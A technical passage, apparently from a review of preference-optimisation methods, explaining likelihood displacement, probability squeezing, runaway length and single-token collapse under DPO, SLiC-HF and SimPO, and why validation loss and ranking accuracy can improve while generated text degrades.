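These opposing changes needn't cancel. Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 80% after "Positive" and 60% after "Negative", with only one alternative word. The gradients of its log-probability with respect to the two words' scores are (0.2, −0.2) in the first context and (0.4, −0.4) in the second. If updates carry over fully between the contexts, the log-probability of "sentiment" in the chosen response changes in proportion to 0.08 − 0.16 = −0.08. The decrease is larger than the increase because the model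 gives the word a lower probability after "Negative", which makes the gradient larger there.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this for responses that differ in one word. To a first approximation, the log-probability of the words before the difference doesn't change, the chosen version of the differing word becomes more likely, and the shared words after it become less likely. The longer the shared ending, the more log-probability the chosen response loses. The proof assumes that the model assigns the shared ending a higher probability after the chosen word than after the rejected one, as in the example.

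In one test of this, GPT-2 small was trained to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were a single word, "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen response became more likely. When both responses also included the word "sentiment", the chosen response became less likely, and its probability fell further when both had the full five-word ending. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in partly opposite directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost parallel.

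However, in the two cases where the chosen response fell, the measured gradients didn't meet the condition for a fall. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues suggest the reason is that the first-order approximation is too loose. The approximation also leaves out the effects of other training pairs and of the optimiser. The condition therefore helps explain why pairs with similar responses are risky, but it can't reliably predict the outcome for a given pair.

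### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Displacement can occur without shared wording. Razin and colleagues found it with one-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say something like it. After supervised fine-tuning on one-word answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with β = 0.1. They repeated this with ten prompts for each setting and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

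The table gives the largest average fall between any two points in training, along with notable tokens that gained probability.

| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Gained probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Another form of "no"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | Other forms of "yes" |
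| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Other forms of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The "other forms" differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, so a user would hardly notice the change. But a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" can also become more likely to answer "Yes".

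The results at individual training steps make this less alarming, because the harmful shift was brief. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points on average by step 5 of the "No over Never" runs. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the three tokens with the largest gains in any run, and a lower-case "no" with a leading space had gained 90 points. If training had stopped early, the model would still have had the shift toward "Yes".

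Many of the falls in the table are also falls from a peak reached during training. In four of the six settings, the chosen token was more likely after 100 steps than at the start. In Gemma-2B, "Yes" had gained 71 points by then and "No" had gained 84. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the model before and after training, so these four settings don't show it at step 100.

The experiments rule out four causes proposed in earlier papers as complete explanations: limited model capacity, interactions between many training pairs, multi-token responses and the initial supervised fine-tuning. The chosen token's probability dropped even when an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. In the base Llama-3-8B, which had no supervised stage, the probability of "Sure" fell from 99% to almost zero at one point during training. Most drops were smaller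 with IPO than with DPO, but in OLMo-1B the probability of "No" still fell from 88% to 1% while "Yes" and "Sure" became more likely.

### How the model's embeddings redirect probability

Before a language model chooses a token, it condenses the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. Each token in the vocabulary has a list of numbers too, its token embedding. A token's score is the inner product of h and its token embedding, and the model turns the scores into probabilities.

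A preference update moves the hidden state h in the direction of the chosen token's embedding minus the rejected token's. Suppose that embeddings have two dimensions, negation and emphasis, and that "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 3) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the direction is (2, 1) − (3, 3) = (−1, −2), which reduces both negation and emphasis. The inner product of this direction with the token's embedding is −4 for "No", −9 for "Never" and 0 for "Yes", so the update lowers the score of "No" relative to "Yes".

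The update also moves the embedding of "No" towards h and that of "Never" away from it. If h has length 1, this adds 1 to the logit change for "No" and subtracts 1 from the change for "Never". The total changes per unit of step size are then −3 for "No", −10 for "Never" and 0 for "Yes". If the model starts with probabilities of 60% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 30% for "Yes", a step of size 0.1 takes them to about 57%, 5% and 38%. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown, but "No" has become less likely and only "Yes" has gained probability.

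Razin and colleagues derive this effect in general form. The chosen token's log-probability falls more when its embedding has a larger inner product with the rejected token's, and when the embeddings of other likely tokens align with the difference between the two. In all six settings in the table, most of that difference was perpendicular to the chosen token's embedding. The perpendicular part was largest relative to the parallel part for "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B (3.14 against 0.16), yet this setting had the smallest fall. The embeddings help show where probability can go, but this measure alone doesn't predict how much will move.

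If we freeze h in the example, only the +1 and −1 remain, and "No" becomes more likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues had analysed a case of this kind, and Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's probability never decreases when there is one prompt, each response is one token long and the hidden embedding is frozen. Squeezing probability onto already likely tokens, which some researchers had proposed as the cause, therefore can't fully explain the drop.

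Training on other prompts can make the preferred response even less likely. This can happen when the chosen token for one prompt is the rejected token for another, but also when the two pairs share no tokens. If another prompt trains the model to prefer "Sure" to "Maybe", some probability can also move from "No" to "Sure" on the first prompt. According to the theory, this happens when "Sure" is already more likely than "Maybe" on the first prompt and the two prompts have similar hidden embeddings.

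### Finding the pairs responsible

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues propose the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = S_c · S_r − ‖S_c‖²

S_c is the sum of the hidden embeddings the model uses to predict each token of the chosen response, and S_r is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score should mean a larger fall in the chosen response's log-probability. The formula resembles g_c · g_r − ‖g_c‖², the one-step expression with its sign reversed, but it needs no gradients. Computing it for a whole dataset therefore takes only one pass through the model.

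The score simplifies a longer expression that has a coefficient between −2 and 2 for each pair of positions in the responses. On average, more than 69% of these coefficients were positive, so Razin and colleagues set them all to 1.

To test the score, they used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm and took five groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They then trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B separately on each group with DPO. On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses became less likely after training on high-scoring pairs and more likely after training on low-scoring ones, and ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the change in likelihood. Neither edit distance (how many changes turn one response into the other) nor the similarity of the final hidden embeddings predicted the falls in likelihood.

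The failure of edit distance can be consistent with the argument about shared wording because the datasets differ. The sentiment responses differed in one word, whereas most UltraFeedback responses are separately written answers with little exact text in common. Two such answers can have very similar hidden embeddings even when their wording differs.

Length probably explains part of the score's success. Nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive, over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so longer responses have larger sums. In the extreme case where every hidden embedding is the same vector of length 1, CHES equals

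(chosen length) × (rejected length − chosen length)

For 40 chosen and 20 rejected tokens this gives −800, and for 20 chosen and 40 rejected it gives +400. Razin and colleagues noticed the same tendency in their data. For Llama-3-8B, one pair among the ten highest scores had 210 chosen and 425 rejected tokens, while one among the ten lowest had 508 chosen and 16 rejected. Comparing the score with the difference in length would show how much the embeddings add.

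They also define a length-normalised version, which replaces the sums with averages over each response's tokens, and use it to select data in their next experiment.

### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

In this experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They kept 435 of the 450 prompts in SORRY-Bench and used 85% of those for training. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, so the pairs were on-policy. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. When both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one.

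The training was meant only to make the models refuse, but after one pass through the data, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

The models refused most requests at the start, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, much like the pair "No" and "Never". An update that separates two refusals can move the model away from what they have in common, making compliance more likely. But this can't be the only cause, because training only on pairs with no refusals also lowered the refusal rate.

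The learning rate may have made the drop larger. For each model, Razin and colleagues chose the highest rate at which the loss still ended below its starting value. That rate was 50 times the one they used in their CHES ranking test.

They then tried three changes. The first added an SFT term on the chosen response. The second kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, about 18 pairs. The third replaced the models' own responses with refusals and non-refusals that people had labelled.

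| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma | Chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Didn't fall |
| DPO, lowest 5% by CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, and by more than with the SFT term |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Didn't fall |

The log-probability columns show the average change in nats on each run's own training pairs. Filtering gave higher refusal rates than the SFT term, even though the chosen responses became much less likely under filtering. So preventing displacement wasn't necessary for better behaviour here. Where the lost probability went mattered more. When one response refuses and the other complies, the update moves the model away from compliance, and probability lost by a particular refusal can go to other refusals.

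Filtering left very little data, and it stopped working when Razin and colleagues kept more than 15% of the pairs. It also mostly removed pairs whose two responses were of the same type. The judge model had already labelled every response, so dropping those pairs directly might have worked as well. A higher refusal rate on unsafe prompts also doesn't show whether the model still answers harmless ones.

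### When a fall is harmless

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For a request such as "write a birthday message", thousands of answers may be equally good, so losing one wording does no harm. A mathematics problem has few correct answers, so almost any displacement is likely to do harm. Razin and colleagues suggest this is one reason earlier studies found that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning tests.

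Sometimes the chosen response ought to become less likely. The label only means that it beat the other response in the pair, and both may be poor. The ideal policy under the RLHF objective changes a response's log-probability by r/β − log Z, with Z as in the derivation of DPO. Suppose β is 1, the chosen response has a reward of 1, the rejected one has 0, and nearly all other responses have 3. Then log Z is about 3, so the ideal policy lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by about 2 nats and that of the rejected one by about 3. A drop in the chosen response's probability is harder to justify if the response comes from a skilled person or a much stronger model.

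This argument probably doesn't justify the fall in the refusal experiment. At β = 0.1, if the ideal policy also lowered the chosen refusal's log-probability by 48 nats, the refusal's reward would have to be 4.8 below β · log Z, an average reward that gives most weight to the best responses. A response at that average would beat the chosen refusal more than 99% of the time. That seems implausible, because the chosen refusal already does what the training is meant to teach.

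### What later work adds

Later papers largely accept that displacement happens. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. *ACPO* (2026) addresses the same problem in models that process images as well as text.

The causes are less settled. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single update on one pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. An unrelated response hardly changed, but responses similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. The paper calls this semantic spillover and suggests it as a possible cause of displacement. That seems reasonable, because lowering the probability of a rejected response could also lower that of a similar chosen one, but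 the test doesn't show this happening, since the chosen response became more likely.

The number of updates may explain the difference, because a test that stops after one update would miss a decline that starts later. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a run in which the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, while the rejected response's fell throughout. Its analysis also finds that DPO's effect depends on the two responses' initial probabilities and on how closely their gradients align.

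## How do empty, repetitive or runaway outputs arise?

When a preference loss lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, the probability of other text rises, and that text can be useless. Some models write longer and longer answers, or stop before writing anything. Others repeat a phrase or a single token, or produce strings of unrelated words. The evidence is strongest for runaway length and single-token repetition, and weakest for empty answers.

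### Runaway length in SLiC-HF

Zhao and colleagues encountered runaway output length in 2023 with a hinge loss on raw log-probabilities. They trained T5-large (770 million parameters) to summarise Reddit posts, using preference pairs from two sources. The direct version used 64,000 human comparisons of summaries that other models had written. In the sample-and-rank version, the fine-tuned model wrote eight summaries of each post, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, trained on the same human comparisons, sorted them into pairs in a knockout tournament. Both versions used a target margin of 1 nat and an SFT term.

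In the direct version, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer and their length never settled. Sample-and-rank converged. For the direct run, Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to pick a checkpoint at which length had grown only moderately, and they report no lengths for later ones. The ranking model also judged the results:

| Training | Words per summary | Win rate against human-written summaries |
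|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| More SFT, on the chosen summaries | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| More SFT, on the best of eight own samples | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| Hinge, direct | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| Hinge, own samples labelled by the ranking model | 38.0 | 86.2% |
| Hinge, own samples labelled by a reward model | 38.4 | 82.4% |

The human-written summaries averaged 27.1 words. The run that used the judge's own labels had the highest win rate. With labels from a separate reward model, sample-and-rank did no better than the direct run's best checkpoint. Using the model's own samples therefore made training more stable but did not clearly improve the best summaries.

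Some lengthening was harmless. Human raters compared four summaries of each of 100 posts and chose the sample-and-rank model's summary as the best 73% of the time. They also rated its summaries highest among those of similar length. The test didn't include the direct version.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the direct run failed because its pairs contained text unlike anything the model would write. That is plausible, but sample-and-rank also had more data. It used about 800,000 sampled summaries, so it could train for much longer before repeating a pair.

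### How a loss can teach length

The hinge loss in these runs sums log-probabilities without dividing by length, which favours pairs in which the longer response won. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −1.3 nats. If the chosen summary has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 30, the raw margin is −52 + 39 = −13, which is below the target of 1, so the pair gets the full gradient. If the lengths are swapped, the margin is +13 and the pair gets no gradient. Even if raters preferred the longer summary in exactly half of such pairs, the hinge would at first train only on that half. The margin of each pair in the other half would have to fall by 12 nats before the pair contributed any gradient.

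*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes a similar argument about DPO. A longer chosen response probably starts out less likely than the rejected one, so training tends to raise its probability, while a longer rejected response only teaches the model to avoid that response. The argument fits the raw hinge better than DPO, because DPO's push depends on ρ, which is the same for every pair at the start. The argument also applies to both versions of SLiC-HF, so it can't explain why only one of them kept producing longer outputs.

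Length can also drift because of the marker that ends a response. Imagine a model that stops with the same probability q at every token. For a response of n tokens, including the end marker, these choices contribute (n − 1) · log(1 − q) + log q to the log-probability. In the margin, log q cancels:

margin from stopping = (chosen length − rejected length) · log(1 − q)

If the chosen response is 10 tokens longer, this is −0.34 nats at q = 1/30 and −0.17 at q = 1/60. It reaches its maximum of zero at q = 0, where the model never stops. Neither response could then occur, but the loss depends only on the difference between their log-probabilities.

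If the chosen response is 10 tokens shorter, the margin rises with q, from 6.9 nats at q = 1/2 to infinity as q approaches 1, so this model would end up writing nothing. A real model's chance of stopping depends on the text so far, which should make both drifts much weaker. An SFT term opposes both extremes because its loss includes −log q, which grows without limit as q approaches 0, and −(n − 1) · log(1 − q), which grows without limit as q approaches 1. However, the SFT term in the direct SLiC-HF run didn't keep the length stable.

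If every pair in the dataset gets the same push, the direction of the drift in this toy model depends only on the average length difference. Even a small difference would be enough to cause drift, which may be why DPO lengthens answers so much. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues. Preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2, a difference of 8%, compared with 5% for the dialogues. Yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average, often longer than almost anything in the data, and a smaller β made them longer still. On the dialogues, most of the growth came within the first tenth of an epoch.

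Park and colleagues attribute this to errors in the reward that DPO learns implicitly. For a single response y, this reward is β · log[π(y) / ref(y)], which is that response's component of βρ. The reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on the trained models' own answers. Park and colleagues conclude that the model exploits a length bias that exists only outside the training data.

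But some of that correlation would appear even without a length bias. On text sampled from the policy, the average of log(π / ref) at each position is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so the sum tends to be larger for longer samples. At 0.1 nats per token, the sum is 5 nats for a 50-token answer and 15 for a 150-token answer. The correlation therefore doesn't establish why length doubled, though the doubling itself is a solid result.

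A more direct test is to change DPO's sum over tokens. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) includes the same number of randomly selected tokens from each response. This significantly reduced verbosity in three models, so summing over unequal numbers of tokens probably causes part of the verbosity.

### Squeezing probability onto likely tokens

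A different mechanism may favour repetition. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls it the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax, the function that turns token scores into probabilities. When a training step lowers the log-probability of one token, that token's score falls by c · (1 − p), where p is its probability and c is the step size. The score of every other token rises by c times its own probability, so the most likely of these gain the most.

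The table shows one such step with c = 1 and an invented vocabulary of four tokens.

| Token | Before | After a push against D | After a push against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 71% | 45% |
| B | 25% | 21% | 36% |
| C | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| D | 5% | 1% | 6% |

When the update pushes down token D, token A gains 11 percentage points of probability. D started with fewer than 5, so the other 7 come from B and C, which the update didn't target. When the update pushes down A, every other token gains. Ren and Sutherland prove that the targeted token's probability always falls and that the most likely other token's probability always rises. The remaining probabilities tend to fall if the model was already confident or if the targeted token was already unlikely.

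The push on a rejected token's score doesn't fade as the token's probability p falls, because 1 − p approaches 1. Each further step barely lowers that probability but keeps sharpening the rest of the distribution. Under DPO, the steps shrink only as ρ grows. A hinge loss stops them once the margin reaches its target, which Ren and Sutherland describe as a hard version of the same restraint.

The researchers tested this with Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, and answers to other questions. All of these became less likely during DPO. To find out where the lost probability went, they fed the model each chosen response and recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token at every position. The total rose from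 −113 to −63 nats in eight epochs. By comparison, ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the chosen responses from −130 to −90 nats.

A sharper distribution makes loops harder to leave. If each token of a ten-token phrase has a 90% chance of following the previous one, the model repeats the whole phrase 35% of the time. At 99%, it does so 90% of the time.

Ren and Sutherland didn't measure repetition. They offer the connection as a possible explanation, citing work on repetitive text from 2020, before DPO existed. They also measured the model's most probable token at each position in a given response, and those tokens needn't form a text the model would write. The experiment therefore shows that DPO sharpens the model's predictions, which makes repetition easier but doesn't guarantee it.

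If squeezing is worst for unlikely rejected responses, making those responses more likely before DPO should help, and their results give this prediction some support. They ran supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then DPO as usual. ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the standard model's in 47% of cases before DPO and in 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude 3 as the judge, the share rose from 47% to 60%. The tracked responses also lost probability more slowly. But this model was trained on twice as many responses in the supervised stage, which may account for some of the gain.

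The proof covers only the update that lowers the rejected response's probability, and it assumes the model's hidden states stay fixed. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same context, raising the chosen token's probability can cancel the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate once the contexts differ, as they do in most of a long response.

Later papers explain squeezing differently. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, finds that it occurs when the rejected response is already easy to distinguish from the preferred one. The loss on such a pair is small, but the gradient from the rejected response can still be large and noisy. The paper attributes squeezing to a failure to regulate that gradient rather than to an inherent flaw in preference training. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space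 Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to the curvature of the loss, because updates that make rejected responses less likely cause errors to grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most.

### Collapse onto a single token

Squeezing favours tokens that were already likely. But in some runs, the model ends up repeating a token it would almost never have written before training. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. The loss trained the model to pick the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. It scored each response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model.

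After 504 steps, or three passes through the data, the model ranked the best response first on 99.5% of 600 unseen lists and ordered more than 94% of response pairs correctly. But 96% of its samples were degenerate, and almost all of them repeated "textt", a fragment from the rarest part of the vocabulary. This token had gained 89% of the probability that other tokens had lost since the start of training.

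Li and colleagues repeated the training with 17 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, for up to six times as many steps. They count 14 as collapsed. In 12 of these, a single token came to dominate the output. The other two cycled through the forms of one word, "collision" in Qwen2.5-14B and "crash" in Gemma-2-9B. Of the three that didn't collapse, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B trained for at most three times the base number of steps. Even so, 39% of Phi-3-mini's samples already repeated "speed". Llama-3.2-3B is the clearest exception, because its samples stayed nearly as fluent as before even after six times the base number of steps.

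The count of 14 is a little high because a run counts as collapsed if one token takes most of the lost probability, even when most samples still look normal. Eleven of the 17 models visibly broke down in most of their samples. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, no more than 22% of samples failed on either measure of repetition. These three runs weren't necessarily healthy, though, because a repeating token can go unnoticed if it appears only after the model has finished its visible answer.

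Li and colleagues traced the collapse to the model's hidden states (also called hidden embeddings), from which it computes token scores. They ran the same responses through the model before and after training and subtracted the old hidden states from the new ones. Much of the change was the same across responses, and they call the average change the common-mode offset. In six runs, the offset computed from a single response typically had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the overall average, and the cosine similarity between the offsets for chosen and rejected responses ranged from 0.83 to 0.996.

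A shared offset can ruin generation without changing the ranking of responses. Suppose the model's most likely token has a probability of 70%, and a rare token's score is 20 nats lower. If the offset raises the rare token's score by 30 nats, its probability rises to more than 99.99%, and every other token's log-probability falls by about 9.6 nats. If this happens at every position, the chosen and rejected responses both lose about 9.6 nats per token, so the per-token margin doesn't change.

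In four collapsing runs, adding the trained offset to the original model's hidden states lowered the scores of both responses by 15 to 65 nats per token, but moved the margin by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats in an average list.

This explains why the loss does so little to stop the offset, but not why training produces one. Supervised fine-tuning on the driving data also produced a large shared offset, although it raised no token's score by more than 3.4. So the offset isn't specific to preference training. The ranking loss seems to enlarge it and turn it towards particular tokens.

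### Adding and removing the offset

Li and colleagues tested in four ways whether the offset causes the collapse.

The change in the hidden states was split into an offset shared by all positions and a remainder that differs between them. Adding only the offset to the original model's hidden states made the repeated token the most likely one at nearly every position of the rejected responses, while adding only the remainder rarely did.

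In the second test, they subtracted the offset from the rejected responses' hidden states whenever they computed the loss, so pointing the offset at one token no longer lowered the rejected scores. On Llama-2 with the driving data, the offset still grew to most of its usual size, but it no longer pointed at any token and the collapse didn't happen.

In the third test, Li and colleagues moved the trained offset into an untrained copy of the base model. The repeated token then dominated the output on every held-out prompt, while random offsets of the same size did not have this effect. When they removed the part of the offset that pointed at this token, the model repeated a different token instead, so banning the repeated token would not fix the model.

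Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the token scores during generation cut the collapsed model's share of degenerate answers from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. Subtracting the full effect left 7% of answers degenerate, and correcting only the score of "textt" left 22%. The repaired model continued text normally but still didn't give its answers in the required format.

These tests agree closely and make a strong case that the offset produces the collapse in the Llama-2 driving run. Li and colleagues also found some evidence, which they don't consider conclusive, against a rival explanation that all the token scores generally drift upward. When a penalty shrank the overall scale of the scores by a factor of 2.5, about 65% of the lost probability still went to one token, compared with 74% without the penalty.

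### When one token takes over

Whether the offset breaks the model depends on two numbers at each position: how far the original model scored its top token above the rare one, and how much the offset raises the rare token relative to that top token. Li and colleagues define the dose as the second number divided by the first. If the offset is the only change to the original model, it follows arithmetically that the rare token ranks first when the dose exceeds one. The threshold also held in real training runs. Among 510 snapshots from 13 runs, none with a median dose below one had the rare token ranked first at most positions.

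A dose above one isn't always enough to make a token the most likely one across positions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the dose for the word fragment "e" reached 2.75, but "e" became the most likely token at only 29% of positions. Changes that vary by position can counteract the offset, and may have done so in this model.

The original model typically puts its most likely token 17 to 39 nats ahead of the rare token, so the offset can grow for a long time without a visible effect. The change is then abrupt, because each extra nat multiplies the rare token's odds by 2.7. Against a single competitor, a token's probability rises from 0.7% when it is 5 nats behind to 99.3% when it is 5 nats ahead. In nine models with regular snapshots, the change took only 100 to 300 steps.

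Models usually collapse onto rare tokens because many of them have unusually large embeddings, so the same offset raises their scores more. Models can also collapse onto ordinary tokens, as Llama-2 did with the fragment "Conf" on UltraFeedback.

If the lost probability goes to the end marker, the answer is empty or breaks off early. Li and colleagues saw a tendency towards this in long runs of two OLMo models. When they penalised the offset, no single token took over, but about half of the lost probability went to punctuation and premature end markers. They don't report how many answers were empty, because they count nearly empty and repetitive answers together as degenerate samples.

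### Per-token ranking, SimPO and DPO

The loss used in the driving runs has a much larger stopping margin than SimPO or DPO. On UltraFeedback pairs with β = 0.12, it keeps pushing noticeably until the margin reaches about 42 nats per token, by the 1% convention used earlier. At that margin, the average token of the chosen response would be more than a billion billion times as probable as that of the rejected one. The stopping margin is about 2.4 nats per token for SimPO at β = 2.5 and γ = 1, and about 0.3 for DPO at β = 0.1.

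Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with each of these losses on the same 15,700 pairs and repeated some runs on other models. The base training length was three passes through the data. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

| Loss and starting model | Budget | Dose | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
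| Per-token ranking | 1× | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with reference model | 1× | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1× | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO | 3× | 0.53 | 28% | 6% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 3× | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights trained, Llama-3.1-8B | 3× | 1.30 | 86% | 3% |
| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 1× | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 3× | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
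| DPO | 1× | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference model to the per-token loss didn't prevent the collapse, so the reference model alone can't be what keeps DPO from collapsing. SimPO collapsed only in long runs that started from base models. The SimPO runs that started from a fine-tuned model, as its developers recommend, stayed well below a dose of one.

The samples in the first SimPO row fail differently. They rarely repeat themselves, but they are strings of unrelated words, and the reward model scored them above the base model's samples on only 7% of prompts. Repetition counts don't detect this failure, but the base model assigns such text very low probability. When training started from the fine-tuned model, the longer run showed a milder decline. The samples' negative log-likelihood under the starting model rose from 1.35 to 3.86 nats per token, and the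 win rate fell from 63% to 34%.

SimPO's offset doesn't seem to cause the unrelated words. Adding it to the base model left the model's text about as likely as before, and the samples that failed were repetitive. Li and colleagues don't identify what does cause the unrelated words.

They conclude that DPO avoids the collapse because its stopping margin is low. That fits the table, but their sweep over β suggests it isn't the whole explanation. Lowering β to 0.0003 raises DPO's stopping margin to about 92 nats per token, more than twice that of the loss that collapsed, yet the dose stayed below one. Conversely, the per-token loss with β = 10 has a stopping margin of only 0.5 nats, close to DPO's, but its samples still degraded into unrelated words. Summing log-probabilities over the response therefore seems to protect generation by some means other than keeping the stopping margin low.

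Unequal lengths may be part of the reason. In the earlier example, an offset lowered every token's score by 9.6 nats. If the chosen response has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 20, their summed scores fall by 384 and 192 nats, and the margin shrinks by 192. A loss on summed scores would rise steeply on such a pair. With per-token averages, the margin stays the same whatever the lengths. Summing scores, which encourages long answers, may therefore also penalize a shared offset, though nobody seems to have tested this.

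*ECHO* is a preprint from October 2026, and other groups haven't had time to repeat its experiments. Li and colleagues ran three random seeds for the main settings, which all collapsed onto the same tokens, and one seed for everything else. Most of the runs started from base models, whereas preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning. However, before a run that trained all of Llama-2's weights, they predicted in writing that it would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250.

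### Would a hinge loss avoid the collapse?

Li and colleagues didn't test a hinge loss, but their results suggest that the usual versions would be fairly safe from collapse onto a single token. The SLiC-HF hinge and the reference-adjusted hinge with β = 0.1 both use summed log-probabilities, as DPO does, and at typical response lengths both go flat well below DPO's stopping margin. A hinge on per-token averages with a large target would have neither advantage.

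Even with a low stopping margin, pairs where the starting model strongly favours the rejected response can still need a lot of training. Zhao and colleagues' direct run used a low stopping margin and an SFT term, but its summaries still kept getting longer.

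## Why do validation metrics look good when the text is bad?

The usual checks after preference training are the validation loss, the average margin and the ranking accuracy on held-out pairs. All three can improve while the model's own answers become repetitive or empty. They measure only how the model scores the two responses in each pair, so they miss nearly everything else it might write.

### Changes that cancel

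All three numbers depend only on the difference between two scores, so they don't change if both scores fall by the same amount. Li and colleagues prove that a loss that depends only on this difference can't be used to identify such a shared change, however much preference data is available. A larger validation set therefore only measures the same difference more precisely. If the validation loss includes an SFT term, that term rises when the chosen response becomes less likely, but the preference part can fall enough to hide the increase.

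### Scoring a text and writing one

To score a held-out response, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, so a bad prediction doesn't affect the next one. When the model generates text, it has to continue from the tokens it has already picked, so one mistake can lead to others.

Suppose that at every token, a model has a 0.5% chance of entering a loop it never leaves. On a held-out response of 300 tokens, this lowers the log-probability by about 0.005 nats per token, or 1.5 nats in total. If the chosen and rejected responses are equally long, this reduction cancels out of the margin. But when the model generates 300 tokens itself, it enters a loop 78% of the time.

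The direct SLiC-HF run had a similar mismatch, with a loss that fell as expected while the summaries kept getting longer.

### Held-out pairs with the same shortcuts

A validation set is usually a random sample held out from the same preference data as the training set, so the same models wrote the responses and the same raters labelled them. If the longer response won in 65% of the training pairs, it probably won in about 65% of the validation pairs too. A model that has learned only to favour length would then have a ranking accuracy of about 65%, which looks respectable.

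*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) gives an example of how a model can learn such a shortcut. The trained model's answers were about 200 characters longer when GPT-4o chose the preferred responses than when the larger model's response was always preferred. This is probably because language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers. Validation pairs labelled by GPT-4o would share this bias, so the longer answers could look like an improvement.

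### Zero loss and an empty answer

A hinge loss of zero on the validation set means only that every pair has reached its target margin. With SLiC-HF's target of 1 nat, each chosen response is then at least 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one, but both may be extremely unlikely. We also can't use the loss to choose between checkpoints where it is zero. A small positive loss is hard to interpret because it is an average. A loss of 0.1 could mean that every pair is 0.1 nats short of its target, or that one pair in a hundred is 10 nats short and the rest meet it.

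A model can have a perfect score and almost never give a useful answer. For example, suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and only three responses are possible. The dataset has one pair, with "Paris" chosen and "Lyon" rejected.

| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Paris" | 40% | 0.1% |
| Probability of "Lyon" | 50% | 0.000001% |
| Probability of an empty answer | 10% | 99.9% |
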